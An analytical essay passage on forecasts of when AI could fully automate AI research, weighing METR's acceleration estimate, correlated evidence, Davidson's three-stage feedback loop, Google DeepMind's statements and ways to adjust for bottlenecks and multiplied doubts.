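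Filtering this way treats the 1.7x as known. Suppose instead that METR's findings were five times as likely if the true figure is at least 1.7x as if it is lower. The chance of 1.7x or more then rises from 4% to only 17%. If the findings were twenty times as likely, it rises to 45%. These ratios are invented, and the model's 4% isn't fully reliable either. Its developers took the surprise as a sign that something in the model was wrong, and looked for the fault without reaching a firm conclusion. Still, a surprising measurement should move a forecaster partly towards the new figure, and less far when the measurement is uncertain.

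Another version of the forecast required a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026. This moved the dates later, even though AI's contribution would have had to grow from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months. The simulations behind the February date must typically assume even faster growth.

None of these methods directly tests whether the measure carries over to the target. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR says the link to broader real-world ability is uncertain. METR also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life". OpenAI's agents still failed most tasks that would take a person half a day. A Superhuman AI Researcher would have to do all of this work without people.

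### Do the methods confirm one another?

Most of the dates fall within about a year of each other, but they share a lot of evidence. The filtered model relies on METR's estimate of the acceleration, and the research-taste extrapolation relies on the same recent pace of progress. The uplift-per-point method combines AI's estimated speed-up with the index, and one version also needs the staff surveys. Labour uplift and automation levels don't depend on METR's conclusion, so they are the best check on the others. Labour uplift gives mid-2028 and automation levels give late 2027, which are among the later dates in the table. But these figures come from Anthropic, as does most of the data METR analysed.

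The effect of shared evidence is easy to calculate. If n estimates each have a typical error of s, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the typical error of their average is

s × √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n].

Suppose six methods each have a typical error of 12 months. If the errors are independent, the average of the six has an error of about 5 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, the average has an error of more than 10 months, and adding a hundred more methods of the same kind would barely reduce it. (The 12 months and the 0.7 are made up for illustration.) Agreement between these methods helps to rule out a mistake in any one calculation, but it does little to rule out an error they all share, such as Anthropic's index exaggerating the acceleration.

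Most of the simple methods also leave out any further speed-up as AI takes over more of the research. This omission pushes their dates later, so although the methods share evidence, not every error they share makes the forecast too early.

### Davidson's three stages

Whether AI research will keep accelerating is a separate question from when AI can do it all. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages:

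1. Better AI supplies more research labour.
2. More labour increases the total research effort, which also depends on chips for experiments.
3. More research effort produces better AI.

Without extra chips, the loop accelerates only if the three stages together are strong enough to make each improvement of the same size take less time than the one before. If each takes 80% as long as the last, and the first takes a year, the second takes about ten months and the third about eight. If each takes 110% as long, because discoveries get harder faster than AI gets better at making them, progress slows even though AI does all the work.

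Davidson now thinks more capable AI adds much more research labour than previously expected, since a moderate rise in the index brought a big increase in labour. Davidson also thinks each unit of research effort produces a little more progress than expected, because reinforcement learning made progress easier. Someone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should raise the estimate of progress per unit of effort by more, since it would then have to explain more of the acceleration.

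Computing power could still hold research back at the second stage. Davidson argues that a roughly twofold speed-up from labour alone refutes the strongest bottleneck views, according to which extra labour achieves almost nothing if computing power grows only at its old rate. That is right if computing power for experiments grew no faster than usual. But if Tadepalli is right that Anthropic gave experiments much more, labour and computing power grew together, and the strongest bottleneck views also predict fast progress. Figures for Anthropic's experimental computing power would settle this.

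Davidson considers it more plausible that chips will become a bottleneck later, and the formula Tadepalli uses shows how that could happen gradually. With chips fixed, doubling research effort takes 3.5 times the labour, quadrupling it takes 12 times, and increasing it tenfold takes 66 times. If labour is harder to substitute for chips than the formula assumes, these requirements rise even faster, and research effort may reach a limit that more labour can't raise. Some algorithms may also prove useful only in training runs larger than any yet done, and more researchers couldn't find those without more chips.

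METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and Davidson counts this as evidence against such a bottleneck. The public can put less weight on this finding than METR can, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Davidson now expects AI research to be automated much sooner, but considers runaway acceleration only moderately more likely, saying it "still could go either way". Davidson is also less confident than the AI Futures Project seems to be. The difference between automating research and runaway acceleration matters for the project's two forecasts. A Superhuman AI Researcher could arrive in 2027 at roughly the present pace, according to the simplest extrapolation. For AI to also surpass experts at virtually everything before 2028, the remaining progress would have to fit into a few months, so this forecast depends much more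 on whether chips become a bottleneck.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

If AI assistance doubled the pace at Anthropic, other companies with strong models should see some effect. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computation and organisational investment.

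In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International reported this in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

The two statements conflict less than they seem to. AI can do a large share of the work behind a gain while the overall pace stays the same, for instance if the problems are also getting harder. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements. The October report deserves more weight on pace, because it describes a measured trend and the interview doesn't. The report is moderate evidence against the idea that AI of this level always produces a large speed-up. Together with METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers, it suggests that some of Anthropic's acceleration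 may be specific to Anthropic or to how the acceleration is measured.

It is much weaker evidence against the 2027 date, because only one company has to build a Superhuman AI Researcher for the forecast to come true, and Anthropic may be ahead of the others.

### Allowing for a delay only once

The AI Futures Project already uses judgement to adjust its models' results. In August, Lifland moved the Automated Coder to a later date to allow for data and for unknown flaws in the model. Lifland had past experience to go on. The model behind *AI 2027* gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland's instinctive estimate was 2030, which now looks better. Halstead lowered the model's probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. The authors' overall forecast in November, some time in 2027, was also less extreme than the filtered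 model's median of February.

A reader who thinks they have underestimated some bottleneck can mix two versions of the forecast, one with the delay and one without. Let F(T) be the forecast's probability that the target arrives by date T, q the chance that the bottleneck causes a delay, and d the length of the delay. Then

adjusted probability by T = (1 − q) × F(T) + q × F(T − d).

In an invented example, a forecast gives a 60% chance of reaching the target by a certain date and almost no chance of reaching it two years earlier. A reader who sees a 30% chance of a two-year delay would adjust the 60% to 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 0%, or 42%. If the forecast gives 85% by two years after that date, the adjusted figure is 0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 60%, or about 78%. The possible delay takes 18 points off the near date but only about 7 off the later one, because even with the delay there is a 60% chance of reaching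 the target by then.

If Lifland already allowed for a shortage of data in the 60%, a reader who takes off another 30% for data counts the shortage twice. The reader can avoid this by starting from the unadjusted model or by including only the part of the delay that the 60% doesn't already include.

A forecaster who considers several bottlenecks can also count the same delay twice. Suppose a shortage of chips and a shortage of good research judgement each have a 30% chance of causing a two-year delay. If they are independent, there is a 49% chance of neither, and the 60% falls to 29%. If both would happen in the same circumstances, there is a 70% chance of neither, and the answer stays at 42%.

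### Multiplying too many doubts

Critics who count the same doubt many times can make almost any forecast look very unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls one version of this the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone lists many steps that must all happen, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a tiny number.

Yudkowsky's best-known example is Nate Silver's forecast in August 2015 that Donald Trump had about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky thinks people make three mistakes in such calculations. They forget that surviving the early stages makes a candidate more likely to survive the later ones. They are reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100%. And they leave out ways of reaching the result that skip some of the steps.

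Small differences in the probability of each step have a large effect on the result. Ten steps at 80% each give 11% overall, while ten at 95% give 60%. In AI research, if AI can choose good experiments, it can probably also write the code for them, so a critic who has already allowed for doubt about the first should give the second a high probability.

Multiplying probabilities is valid when every step is necessary and each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Some outcomes need many things to go right, and a forecaster who dismisses every list of required steps as a fallacy can't recognize when a plan is fragile. Silver's 2% estimate may have been bad, but one miss doesn't show that the method is biased, since things with a 2% chance sometimes happen. To show that people who multiply stages usually arrive at probabilities that are too low, someone would have to collect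 many such forecasts and compare them with what happened.

A critic can avoid most of the problem by keeping the list of conditions short and adding the other routes back at the end. Suppose there is a 70% chance that METR's central estimate is about right, an 80% chance that AI's contribution keeps growing, a 60% chance that the skills carry over to work that no program can check, and an 80% chance that there are enough chips, each assuming the earlier conditions hold. The product is 27%. These numbers are invented too, and 27% is only the chance that this argument works. If some other route would succeed in a fifth of the remaining cases, the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is about 41%.
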